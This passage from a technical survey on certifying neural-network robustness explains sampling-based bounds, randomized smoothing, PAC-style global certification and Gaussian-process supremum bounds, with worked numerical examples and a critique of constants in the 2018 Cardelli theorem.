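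Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but misclassify inputs when run with a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested failed to detect this. Their attack, like Murray's, requires manipulating the weights. If nobody has done so, rounding matters mainly when the bound meets the threshold by a small margin.

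The organizers of VNN-COMP faced such borderline cases when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance on the input region, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample just outside the region, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly in the region, and the organizers run the network themselves in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earns points, but it no longer counts against another tool's proof. Anyone who checks a certificate with an attack can follow the same procedure, running the network in the deployed software instead.

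## Bounding by sampling inputs or adding noise

A verifier analyzes every layer of a network, and its bounds often become loose or slow to compute as the network grows. Sampling only requires running the network, so it works for any size and architecture. But the certificates hold only with a stated probability, and many cover only most of the region.

### Testing random inputs from the region

Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at most B over a box T. We draw N inputs independently and uniformly from T and measure |f(x) − f(x*)| at each one. Let v be the violating share, meaning the fraction of T's volume where the change exceeds B. A single draw misses this part of the box with probability 1 − v, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − v)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−vN). If v were greater than ln(1/β)/N, that probability would be less than β. When no sample violates the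 bound, we can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − β that

v ≤ ln(1/β)/N.

With N = 10,000 and β = 0.001, the limit is about 0.0007. The formula doesn't depend on the number of input values or on anything about the network. Increasing the confidence by lowering β from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the limit.

This is still far from a worst-case bound, because part of the box can extend far in every direction yet have almost no volume. A sub-box with half the side length fills a quarter of a square, but only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, of a 100-dimensional box. The bound could fail everywhere in that sub-box, and 10,000 samples would almost certainly all fall outside it.

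A single ReLU unit is enough to cause the problem. Take

f(x) = 10 · ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ − 9),

let x* = 0, and let each input move by up to 0.1. In the corner where every input is 0.1, the sum is 10, so the output is 10 as well. But the unit stays off unless the inputs average more than 0.09, which happens on less than 10⁻⁸⁸ of the box. In practice every sample would show an output change of zero, whereas interval propagation immediately gives the correct bound of 10.

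### Fitting the bound to the samples

The test above needs a value of B in advance. Scenario optimization uses the samples to choose the bound. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, give each output y a safety level a·y + b, which is negative if the output is unsafe. For a classifier, this can be the margin between the predicted class and a rival. They then pick a family of sets with q adjustable numbers, such as balls with an adjustable center and radius. Among the sets that contain every sampled output, they look for the one whose lowest safety level is highest. If this optimization problem is convex and

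N ≥ (2/v) · (ln(1/β) + q),

then with confidence 1 − β the set contains the outputs for all but a share v of the random inputs. A ball in two dimensions has q = 3, so v = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵ require 581 samples.

Fitting the smallest possible set to the outputs and then checking whether that set is safe can fail even when every output is safe. In one of their examples, the outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and an output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. The smallest disk containing the triangle has center (1, 0) and radius 1, so it reaches down to −1 and the check fails. A larger disk with center (1, 1) and radius √2 also contains the triangle but reaches down only to about −0.41, so it certifies that the outputs are safe.

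For a bound on output change, the fitted value of B is the largest change in the sample. With this one adjustable number, the general formula requires 25,026 samples for v = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁵, but about 11,500 are enough. More than a share v of the inputs can produce a larger change than any in the sample only if all N samples miss the top share v, so the simple argument given earlier applies.

Unlike a worst-case certificate, Anderson and Sojoudi's sampling method can certify regions that contain adversarial examples. In experiments on two small classifiers of handwritten digits, they computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, which averaged about 0.07 over ten images. With v = 0.001, their method certified regions with a radius of more than 0.1. Regions of that size typically contain adversarial examples, but these take up less than 0.1% of the volume. Anderson and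 Sojoudi present this as an advantage when the only threat is random noise. Even then, the samples must come from the same distribution as the noise in deployment.

Sampling can be much more informative than linear bounds when noise is the only concern. On a network with three layers of 1,024 units, where each pixel could move by up to 0.5, a method based on linear bounds could only show that the margin exceeded −6,872 with 99.9% probability. Sampling raised this lower bound to 6.9, a positive margin, with a one in 100,000 chance of error.

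### Estimating a Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients

CLEVER, introduced by Weng and colleagues, estimates the worst case by extrapolating from samples. It draws many batches of points near x* and keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large batches approximately follow one of a few standard distributions. CLEVER fits the reverse Weibull distribution, the one with a finite upper limit, to these maxima and uses the fitted limit as the local Lipschitz constant when computing the radius.

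The fitted limit can be higher than every gradient norm in the sample, so it is usually a better guess than the sample maximum. But the theory describes the limit of infinitely large batches, and CLEVER gives no error bound for batches of a given size. If the fitted limit is below the true constant, the estimated radius may be too large. For the ReLU unit above, the sampled gradients would all be zero, and so would the estimated change. Goodfellow's counterexample needed a staircase function to hide the gradients, but an ordinary unit can do the same in high dimension. CLEVER is useful for comparing networks or finding weak ones, but its output is not a certificate, even a probabilistic one.

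### Replacing the network with a smoothed one

Randomized smoothing gets around the problem of tiny regions by changing the function. Take any classifier f, the base classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Let η be the noise and let

p_c(x) = P(f(x + η) = c)

be the probability that f outputs class c. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class with the largest probability. A region with almost no volume hardly affects these probabilities, so it cannot make g change its label. Suppose the leading class has probability p > 1/2 at x*. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the label of g then stays the same within Euclidean distance

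R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x*, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

To see why, let A be the set of inputs that f assigns to the leading class. Noise around x* lands in A with probability p. Now move the input by a distance r in some direction. The noise moves along with it, so points farther ahead become more likely and points farther behind become less likely. Of all sets that start with probability p, the one that loses the most is therefore a half-space, made up of everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. For its probability to be p at the start, this boundary has to be σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x*. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead, so the probability has fallen to

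Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Any other set A still has at least this probability. If r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the probability stays above 1/2, so the class remains the most probable.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The formula also bounds how much the smoothed probability can change. At a distance of 0.5, it can fall from 0.99 to no lower than 0.908. The radius is exact if f has a flat decision boundary, but the true radius may be larger for other classifiers.

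When no class has a probability above 1/2, this formula gives nothing. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares it with a version that also uses the probability p₂ of the second most likely class:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

For example, with σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.2, this gives a radius of about 0.18.

The guarantee applies only to g, so anyone who certifies g but deploys the base classifier f has no certificate. With p = 0.99, f outputs some other label on 1% of the noisy copies, and it could do the same at x* itself. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists the lack of a guarantee for f as a key limitation of its own smoothing method, which is unsuitable where the output has to match the original network's, as in a physics simulation.

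### Estimating the probability

The certifier replaces the exact p with a lower confidence bound computed from the votes on N noisy copies of x*. If all N copies get the same label, the bound is β^(1/N), by the same argument as for the violating share. For N = 10,000 and β = 0.001, the bound is 0.9993, so even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most 3.2σ. Ten times as many samples raise the maximum only to 3.8σ.

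The number of samples is a practical obstacle. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet image, which adds up to more than 1,500 GPU-hours for the usual test set of 50,000 images. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities and calibrates its predictions on held-out data. This is faster, but such calibration generally gives a guarantee that holds on average over inputs, which is weaker than a guarantee for a particular x*. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) propagates the noise through a linear approximation of the network and reports a nearly tenfold speedup. Its certificates are sound only if they account for the approximation error.

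*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates, objects that smoothing can certify an input that is not robust. It puts the usual rate of such errors below 0.1%, but argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it would take many more samples. It is right about the rate if the application needs certainty. Its claim about samples is weaker, at least when the vote is unanimous, because the number needed for a given lower bound grows only with ln(1/β), so reducing the error rate β from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples.

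The deployed classifier has to sample too. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and abstains if the vote is too close. Each prediction therefore requires many runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong about g's output.

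### Current results

Most networks classify noisy images badly, so smoothing a normally trained network rarely works. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* compares several earlier methods on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. At a radius of 0.5, with distance measured as the sum of the changes to all the input values, these methods certified only 10–13% of images for a normally trained network, compared with 56–70% when the training images also contained noise.

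Another solution is to remove the noise before classifying. The denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier, so the proof still applies. The best recent results use diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. However, the denoised image differs from the original by an amount proportional to the model's error in estimating the noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes this error especially harmful and train the classifier on the resulting images.

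The table shows their results on ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies per image and β = 0.001. The last row gives the largest change that fits inside the Euclidean ball when every value in a 224-by-224 color image changes by the same amount.

| Euclidean radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |
| Accuracy without perturbation | 79% | 79% | 79% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
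| Equal change to every value, in units of 1/255 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues call these results state of the art. They tested only 100 images, so each percentage has a standard error of about four or five points. Their lead over the previous method, five to seven points at most radii, is therefore uncertain. Still, the base classifier and denoiser together have about 640 million parameters, far more than any network in the verification benchmarks above.

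The sharp drop between 1.5 and 2.0 comes from a change in noise level. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.6, so larger radii require σ = 1. But more noise makes images harder to classify, which lowers accuracy even without a perturbation.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, argue that no single noise level σ does well at both small and large radii. Choosing σ separately for each input would help, but an attacker could then move the input to where σ differs and the original certificate no longer applies. They prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and a second to classify the image. The certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their failure probabilities add. On ImageNet they report relative improvements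 of 9–17% at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. On CIFAR-10 the method requires about 60% more computation per prediction than ordinary smoothing.

### What high dimension does to smoothing

The radius formula doesn't contain the input dimension d, but the dimension matters in two ways. First, the certified region is a Euclidean ball, and the largest box it contains has a half-width of only R/√d, where R is the ball's radius. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, a radius of 1 therefore covers changes of at most 0.66/255 to every value at once, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

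This is less of a problem on smaller images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a ball of radius 0.5 contains a box with half-width 2.3/255. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 test images at this radius, close to the 66.0% that certified training achieved for a box of half-width 2/255 in the previous section. However, the smoothing result has a small chance of error for each image and applies only to the smoothed classifier.

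The second effect is the amount of noise. The noise vector typically has length σ√d, which is about 194 for an ImageNet image with σ = 0.5. That is about 170 times the radius of 1.16 in the example above, so the classifier has to recognize images under random changes much larger than the adversarial changes it can be certified against. Denoising helps, but Hedayatnia and colleagues observe that their kind of denoiser makes larger errors in high dimension.

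### From one input to a whole distribution

All of these methods certify one input at a time. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, extend local checks to inputs that nobody has checked. Let rob(x) be the distance from x to the nearest change of label, as measured by some local check, and let conf(x) be the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class. A network can't have a large radius at every input unless it always predicts the same class, because inputs near a decision boundary necessarily have a small one. Blohm and colleagues therefore consider only confident predictions and bound

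P(rob(X) < ρ | conf(X) ≥ κ),

where X is a random input from the data distribution, ρ is a radius and κ is a confidence threshold.

The method draws s inputs and records the radius and confidence for each. For any threshold κ, let M(κ) be the smallest radius among the sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ. If M(0.9) = 0.02, for example, we would like to conclude that new inputs with confidence above 0.9 rarely have a radius below 0.02. This conclusion is difficult to justify because it has to hold for every κ at once, since the user may look up any of them.

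Blohm and colleagues solve this with an ε-net, a sample that contains at least one point from every set in some family that has probability ε or more. (Here ε is a probability, not the size of a perturbation.) Each set in their family consists of the inputs with radius below some ρ and confidence of at least some κ. If the sample is an ε-net and contains no point from one of these sets, that set must have probability below ε. A random sample is an ε-net with confidence 1 − β if

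s ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · (ln(1/β) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))).

Since s appears on both sides, one solves for it numerically. The factor of 2 before ln(2s) is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that sets of this kind can separate in every possible way. This dimension depends only on the two recorded numbers, so the sample size does not change with the size of the network or the number of pixels.

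The probability above is conditional, so the method must also check that confident predictions are not too rare. It uses the same sample to find a confidence level that at least a share p_min of inputs exceed. For all thresholds up to that level, the conditional probability of a radius below M(κ) is less than ε/p_min. With ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and 99% overall confidence, the sample must contain 989,534 inputs, and the bound on the conditional probability is 1%. For a single pair of ρ and κ chosen in advance, the simple test at the start of this section needs only about 53,000 inputs for the same ε. Covering all pairs at once therefore makes the sample about 19 times as large.

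The local check determines how strong the result is. For their largest network, with 9.5 million parameters, Blohm and colleagues used an attack as the check, so the measured radii can be too large, and the guarantee is about how new inputs will fare against that same attack. With auto_LiRPA, a verifier that uses linear bounds, the radii are proved lower bounds, but the check takes longer. Blohm and colleagues relaxed the limit to 5% to reduce the sample to 31,635 inputs. The largest network they checked this way had 1.7 million parameters and took about four hours per run.

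The theorem also assumes independent draws from the true distribution, but few datasets have a million spare images. Blohm and colleagues created their samples by adding noise to validation images. They prove that if probabilities under the true and sampled distributions differ by at most Λ, the limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the values above, Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.005 makes it vacuous. Only differences in radius and confidence matter here, but even those would have to be very small.

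Blohm and colleagues therefore also checked the guarantees on separate test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks. The other 19 runs are 8% of the total, while the intended failure rate was 1%. Blohm and colleagues attribute many of these 19 to particular validation sets that may not have matched the test data, and put the remaining rate at 5 in 180, or about 3%. Some of the apparent failures may also be due to chance, because only about 100 of the 10,000 test images remain at the highest confidence thresholds, and two images with a radius below M(κ) are then enough to exceed the 1% limit.

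## Bounding an infinitely wide network as a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process describes a population of infinitely wide networks. In 2018, Cardelli and colleagues derived an explicit upper bound on the probability that a function drawn from such a process changes by more than δ anywhere in a region T around an input.

### The kernel of a deep ReLU network

The covariances in each layer of an infinitely wide network depend only on those in the layer below, so one can compute the kernel layer by layer. Let σ_w² be the prior variance of the weights, before dividing by the number of units that feed the layer, and σ_b² that of the biases. For an input with d values, the recursion starts from

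K₀(x, y) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/d) x·y.

Each ReLU layer then applies

K_l(x, y) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) · √(K_{l−1}(x, x) · K_{l−1}(y, y)) · (sin β + (π − β) cos β),

where β is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between x and y in the previous layer. After L hidden layers, K_L is the kernel of the network's output.

With σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, variances stay the same from layer to layer. For the two inputs from the earlier example, with variance 1 and correlation 0.99, the kernel distance is 0.141 before the first hidden layer, 0.139 after it and 0.137 after the second, so depth alone barely changes it. A larger σ_w² has more effect. Cardelli and colleagues' model for handwritten digits has σ_w² = 3.19, so each layer multiplies variances by about 1.6 and kernel distances by up to 1.26.

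### Conditioning on training data

Suppose the prior mean is zero and there are N training inputs with values y. Let k(x) be the vector of covariances between x and the training inputs, and let C be the N-by-N matrix of covariances among them. Conditioning on the data gives another Gaussian process z, with mean and kernel

μ̄(x) = k(x)ᵀC⁻¹y, K̄(x, x′) = K(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀC⁻¹k(x′).

The certificate concerns the difference z(x*) − z(x), which is also a Gaussian process, with mean μ̄(x*) − μ̄(x).

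A linear process illustrates the effect of training data. Let z(x) = g·x, where the entries of g are independent standard Gaussians, and suppose that z = 3 at the training input (1, 0). This fixes the slope in the first direction at g₁ = 3 and leaves the slope in the second direction, g₂, random. The difference z(x*) − z(x) then has mean 3(x*₁ − x₁) and standard deviation |x*₂ − x₂|.

The remaining uncertainty depends on the prior. If the entries of g had standard deviation 2 instead of 1, the posterior mean would be the same, but the standard deviation in the second direction would double. More generally, when the training values contain no noise, multiplying any kernel by four leaves every mean prediction unchanged and doubles every posterior standard deviation. Two models with the same mean predictions can therefore get very different certificates, and we can't tell from test accuracy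 which prior scale is right.

### Measuring the region in kernel distance

From here on, the kernel distance between x and y is the standard deviation of z(x) − z(y) after conditioning. It doesn't depend on the test point x*, because z(x*) cancels in the difference between z(x*) − z(x) and z(x*) − z(y). Conditioning never increases kernel distance.

Let N(r) be the smallest number of balls of radius r, in kernel distance, that cover the region T. This number measures how many separate points T behaves like, and its logarithm is the metric entropy of T at radius r.

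Counting these balls exactly is difficult, so Cardelli and colleagues bound their number. They assume that T is a cube with side D and that the kernel distance between any two of its points is at most κ times the Euclidean distance. A Euclidean ball of radius r/κ then lies within a kernel ball of radius r. Filling T with small cubes that each fit inside such a ball leads to

N(r) ≤ (√d · κD/r + 1)^d.

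This count is higher than necessary because the formula uses r/κ as the diameter of the small balls, although it is their radius. The overcount loosens the bound but leaves it valid. For example, in the linear process before conditioning, kernel distance equals Euclidean distance, so κ = 1. With d = 2, D = 0.1 and r = 0.02, the formula gives 65 balls, but 16 are enough, because each ball contains a square with side 0.028 and four such squares span each side of the region.

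### From covering numbers to the expected largest change

The expected maximum over a finite list of inputs is easy to bound. *The Log S-fBM model* (2026) gives a short proof that if N Gaussian variables have mean zero and standard deviation at most σ, their expected maximum is at most σ√(2 ln N), whether or not they are independent. For a thousand variables, the bound is about 3.7σ.

A technique called chaining extends this to infinitely many inputs. Cover T with a few large balls, then with more balls of half the radius, and so on. One can reach any x in T by moving from the center of a large ball to that of a smaller one nearby, and repeating this until the steps become negligible. A step at radius r changes the output by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation of order r. The number of possible steps at that radius depends on N(r), so the largest of them has size of order r√(ln N(r)).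 Adding up all radii gives Dudley's entropy integral. In the form that Cardelli and colleagues use, the expected largest value of a mean-zero process over T is at most

12 ∫ √(ln N(r)) dr.

The integral starts at r = 0. It can stop at the radius where one ball covers T, since ln 1 = 0.

Sources differ on the constant and on the upper limit. *High-Dimensional Function Approximation* (2017) cites a proof by Lifshits that the constant is at most 4√2, or about 5.7. *Reconstruction of log-correlated fields from multiplicative chaos measures* (2024) stops the integral at half the largest kernel distance in T but leaves the constant unspecified. The theorem of Cardelli and colleagues uses the half-distance limit with the constant 12, but the proof in their appendix integrates up to the full largest distance. Half the largest distance is enough if a single ball of that radius covers T, as it does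 for the linear process on a cube. Otherwise, the full distance is safer and at most doubles the integral.

### The Borell-TIS inequality and the 2018 theorem

An expected value is not yet a certificate, because a particular draw can exceed it. The Borell-TIS inequality limits by how much. Let S be the largest value over T of a mean-zero Gaussian process that is bounded on T, and let ξ be its largest variance at any single point. Then

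P(S > E[S] + u) ≤ exp(−u²/(2ξ)).

The supremum of infinitely many Gaussian variables therefore exceeds its mean no more easily than the most variable one among them. Neither the input dimension nor the size of T appears in the exponent. (The version printed in the 2018 appendix lacks the minus sign.)

The theorem needs four constants:

- M, the mean shift, is the largest value of μ̄(x*) − μ̄(x) over T.
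- κ is the largest allowed ratio of kernel distance to Euclidean distance on T.
- R is the largest kernel distance between two points of T.
- ξ is the largest variance of z(x*) − z(x) over T.

The entropy term is

H = 12 ∫₀^{R/2} √(d · ln(√d · κD/r + 1)) dr.

If δ is greater than M + H, then

P(there is an x in T with z(x*) − z(x) > δ) ≤ exp(−(δ − M − H)²/(2ξ)).

If δ is M + H or less, the theorem yields nothing. To get a certificate with failure probability p, one solves for δ:

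δ = M + H + √(2ξ ln(1/p)).

This covers only drops below the value at x*. For changes in both directions, M becomes the largest absolute mean shift and the failure probability doubles.

A lower bound on H gives a quick check of whether the theorem can help. R is at most κ times the cube's diagonal √d · D, so the logarithm in H is at least ln 3 over the whole range of integration, and H is at least 6.3 · √d · R. With ten inputs, H is at least 20 times the largest standard deviation of any difference within T, and with all 784 pixels of a digit image it is at least 176 times as large. At a failure probability of 1%, the last term of δ is about 3√ξ, and √ξ is at most R, so the entropy term is always larger. A much smaller failure probability therefore changes the certificate relatively little.

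A second theorem covers networks with n outputs and measures the change by the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs. It gives each output an equal share of the allowance, (δ − M)/n, and adds up the failure probabilities. With ten classes, the entropy term of each output can therefore be no larger than a tenth of δ. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) avoids this division by using a version of Borell-TIS for the Euclidean length of the output vector. This version applies to independent processes that share one kernel, and the length is no more likely to exceed its expected supremum than a single output is to exceed its own.

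### Bounding the constants over the region

Each constant is a maximum over infinitely many inputs. A grid search could miss the true maximum, so Cardelli and colleagues compute bounds guaranteed to hold throughout T.

They write the kernel as K(x, y) = ψ(φ(x, y)), where φ is simple and ψ is a smooth function of one variable. For the ReLU kernel, φ is essentially the dot product of x and y. For the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice in regression, φ is a weighted sum of squared coordinate differences and ψ is proportional to e^(−φ). Over T, the values of φ lie in some interval, and one can enclose ψ between two straight lines on that interval. If ψ is convex, the upper line joins the endpoints of its graph and the lower line is the tangent at the midpoint. If ψ is concave, the tangent is the upper line and the line joining the endpoints is the lower one. If ψ is partly convex and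 partly concave, one bounds each piece and merges the lines.

The posterior mean is a weighted sum t₁K(x, x₁) + … + t_N K(x, x_N) over the training inputs, with weights t = C⁻¹y. We can bound it from below by replacing each kernel term with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. Linear relaxation makes the same substitution for ReLU units. The result is a weighted sum of the functions φ(x, x_i), and its minimum over a box can be computed directly. For the ReLU kernel, this is the minimum of a single dot product.

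Branch and bound then closes the gap by splitting T into smaller boxes. For example, if ψ = e^(−φ) and φ ranges from 0 to 0.5, the two lines are at most 0.027 apart. If φ only ranges from 0 to 0.25, they are at most 0.007 apart, so halving the interval reduces the error almost fourfold. The error for each training input is multiplied by the size of that input's weight, and the results are added. A posterior mean in which large positive and negative weights nearly cancel therefore needs many more splits.

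For the variance ξ, the covariances between x and the training inputs become separate variables that must lie between their lines. This gives a convex quadratic program with d + N + 1 variables, which standard solvers handle. By the triangle inequality through x*, any two points of T are at most 2√ξ apart, so R = 2√ξ. The appendix gives this bound as 2ξ, which is too small whenever ξ is below 1. For the linear process with d = 2 and D = 0.1, ξ is 0.005 and R is 0.141, while 2ξ is 0.01.

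Cardelli and colleagues compute κ from the prior alone. This is sound because conditioning on data can only reduce kernel distance. For the squared-exponential kernel with prior variance σ² and weights of at most 1 in φ, κ is √2 · σ. A loose κ has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. Doubling it in the linear example, with R unchanged, raises the entropy term by only 15%.

Their formulas for the ReLU kernel assume that every input has length one. A box around an image contains images of other lengths, so anyone who reuses these formulas has to account for how the pipeline rescales a perturbed image.

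Conditioning on N training examples takes time proportional to N³, so ten times as many examples take a thousand times as long. Bounding the mean on one box takes time proportional to N, or to N times the number of layers for a ReLU kernel. The dimension d is a more serious problem, because branch and bound can take time exponential in d. Halving every side of the box once creates 1,024 smaller boxes if ten pixels can vary, and about 10²³⁶ if all 784 can.

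### How tight the certificate is

The linear process z(x) = g·x, before any conditioning, is simple enough to compare the theorem with the exact answer. Let T be a cube with side D and x* at its center. For any g, the largest drop occurs at a corner and equals

(D/2) · (|g₁| + … + |g_d|).

The average of |g_i| is √(2/π), so the expected largest drop is about 0.40 · d · D. By symmetry, the largest rise is the same size, so a bound on the drop also bounds the output change.

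For the theorem, κ = 1, M = 0 and R = √d · D. Substituting r = √d · D · t in the entropy term gives

H = 12 · d · D · ∫₀^{1/2} √(ln(1 + 1/t)) dt.

The integral is about 0.676, so H is about 8.1 · d · D, or 20 times the true expected value. This factor is the same in every dimension.

Now let d = 2, D = 0.1 and p = 1%. The entropy term is 1.62. The largest variance is 0.005, so the Borell-TIS term is 0.0707 × 3.03 ≈ 0.21 and the certificate is δ ≈ 1.84. The sum |g₁| + |g₂| is at most s with probability (2Φ(s/√2) − 1)², which reaches 99% at s ≈ 3.97. The exact bound on the output change in 99% of draws is therefore 0.05 × 3.97 ≈ 0.198, so the certificate is about nine times too large.

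The table shows where the excess comes from. The second row uses Lifshits's constant and counts the balls by their radius. The third row uses the exact expected value with the Borell-TIS inequality.

| Output change not exceeded in 99% of draws (D = 0.1) | d = 2 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 theorem | 1.84 | 82.7 |
| Constant 4√2, fewer balls | 0.86 | 33.8 |
| Exact expected value plus Borell-TIS | 0.29 | 5.5 |
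| Exact value | 0.198 | 4.7 |

Nearly all of the certificate's excess comes from the entropy term, and the Borell-TIS inequality adds little. The entropy term also makes up a larger share of the certificate in higher dimensions, and at d = 100 the certificate is about 18 times too large.

Cardelli and colleagues repeatedly describe their bounds as "tight", on the grounds that the two inequalities are known to give tight bounds on suprema. The example supports this for Borell-TIS. Dudley's integral is tight only in the sense common in probability theory, where a bound is good if it grows at the right rate. Here, both H and the true value are proportional to d · D. Constant factors often don't matter in that field. In *Robust Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference via Sampling-Based Adaptive Active Learning (SALE)*, for instance, Li (2026) only needs to assume that the entropy integral is finite.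 But the certificate is not tight in the usual sense, because a user who has to show that an output moves by less than 0.5 cannot ignore a factor of nine.

### Tighter bounds on the expected supremum

A comparison theorem offers a way around the entropy term. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) explains it as follows: if the differences of one mean-zero Gaussian process always have at least as much variance as those of another, its expected supremum is at least as large too. The 2018 theorem already assumes that kernel distance is at most κ times Euclidean distance. The linear process κg·x has a kernel distance of exactly κ times Euclidean distance, so its expected supremum is an upper bound for the original process. Over a cube this gives

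E[S] ≤ 0.40 · κ · d · D.

This value can replace H without changing the rest of the theorem. If κ is accurate, so that R is close to κ · √d · D, the value is about 20 times smaller than H. It is exact for the linear process, which gives the third row of the table.

The entropy term can still be smaller after training on a lot of data, because it depends mainly on R, which shrinks with the posterior variance, while a κ computed from the prior doesn't. The two bounds are equal when R is about 3% of κ · √d · D. Both are sound, so one can compute both and use the smaller. Computing κ from the posterior would also help, since the comparison bound is proportional to κ.

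When only one input varies, chaining can also be applied directly. *The Log S-fBM model* sums the chaining steps explicitly instead of bounding them by an integral. For very smooth processes, this gives a constant of about 2.0 · κ · D, compared with 8.1 · κ · D for the entropy term and 0.40 · κ · D for the comparison bound.

More advanced theory doesn't necessarily give smaller bounds. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Expected Soft Maxima of Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes that Talagrand's generic chaining gives sharp upper and lower bounds on the expected supremum of every Gaussian process. Generic chaining improves on Dudley's integral for regions that are much longer in some directions than others. But its bounds are again sharp only up to a fixed factor, so a certifier would first need a small explicit value for that factor.

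*Upper tail probability estimates of suprema of Gaussian processes by matrices* (2026) proves lower bounds on the probability that a Gaussian process has a large supremum. If such a bound applies to the kernel in use, it limits how far a valid certificate can be tightened.

Ota (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Near-Maximizers of Gaussian Processes*, proves that for any input whose value is within ε of the maximum, the squared kernel distance to the maximizer is on average at most 4ε times the expected supremum. In the linear example with d = 2 and D = 0.1, an input within 0.001 of the maximum is typically no more than 0.018 from the worst corner, while the center is 0.071 away. An attack that comes close to the largest change has therefore usually found an input near the worst one.

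### The 2018 experiments

Cardelli and colleagues first tested the bound on a regression problem with two inputs. They trained a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel on 128 points whose labels were a noisy quadratic function of the inputs. They then certified squares with side 0.2 around a test point at the origin, where the mean is nearly flat and the variance low, and another at (3, 3), where the mean is steep and the variance high. As expected, the bounds on the failure probability were consistently higher at (3, 3).

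For comparison, Cardelli and colleagues drew 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluated each at 2,025 evenly spaced points around the test point. The share of functions that changed by more than δ estimates the true probability of such a change, but is slightly too low because the worst input may lie between grid points. The upper bounds were closer to these estimates at the origin than at (3, 3), which they attribute to higher variance at (3, 3) and to looser constants. The comparison is of little use for very small probabilities, because even if none of the 10,000 functions changes by more than δ, the true probability could still be as high as 0.0003 at 95% confidence.

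The setting was also favorable. They considered values of δ up to 0.2, and by the quick test above, the theorem can give a bound for such values only if R is below about 0.022. The training data must therefore already have determined local differences almost completely.

The second experiment used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images and the kernel of a network with two hidden layers. The model treats classification as regression on the labels, so its outputs are scores rather than probabilities. Accuracy ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000.

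To keep the dimension low, Cardelli and colleagues certified only small patches of each image. They used SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive spots in images, to select up to five patches in each of three test images, 14 in total. Each pixel value within a patch could change by up to 0.05 or 0.15, while all other pixels stayed fixed. The certificates therefore don't cover changes elsewhere in the image or in several patches at once.

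With the smaller perturbation, most patches had similar bounds. With the larger one, the bounds for some patches almost doubled while others hardly changed, and the patches' ranking changed too. The strength that SIFT assigned to a patch did not predict its robustness. These are upper bounds, so some of the differences may reflect how loose the bounds are rather than how robust the patches are.

Nobody knows how loose the MNIST bounds are. Cardelli and colleagues did not check them by sampling because they thought a fine grid over many pixels would need too many points. But a lower estimate doesn't require a fine grid. One could sample the posterior at x* and a few thousand other inputs in T, such as corners and inputs found by an attack, and count how often the output changes by more than δ. This may miss the worst input, but a large gap between the estimate and the certificate would still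 be a useful warning that the certificate may be loose.

They also used their variance bounds to examine the common defense of rejecting inputs on which the model is unusually uncertain. For one patch per image, they computed the highest variance within the perturbed region relative to the variance at x*. This ratio rose with the number of training images, which makes perturbed inputs easier to detect. But it fell quickly as they added layers, so the defense may work less well for deeper networks.

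### Certificates for the average prediction

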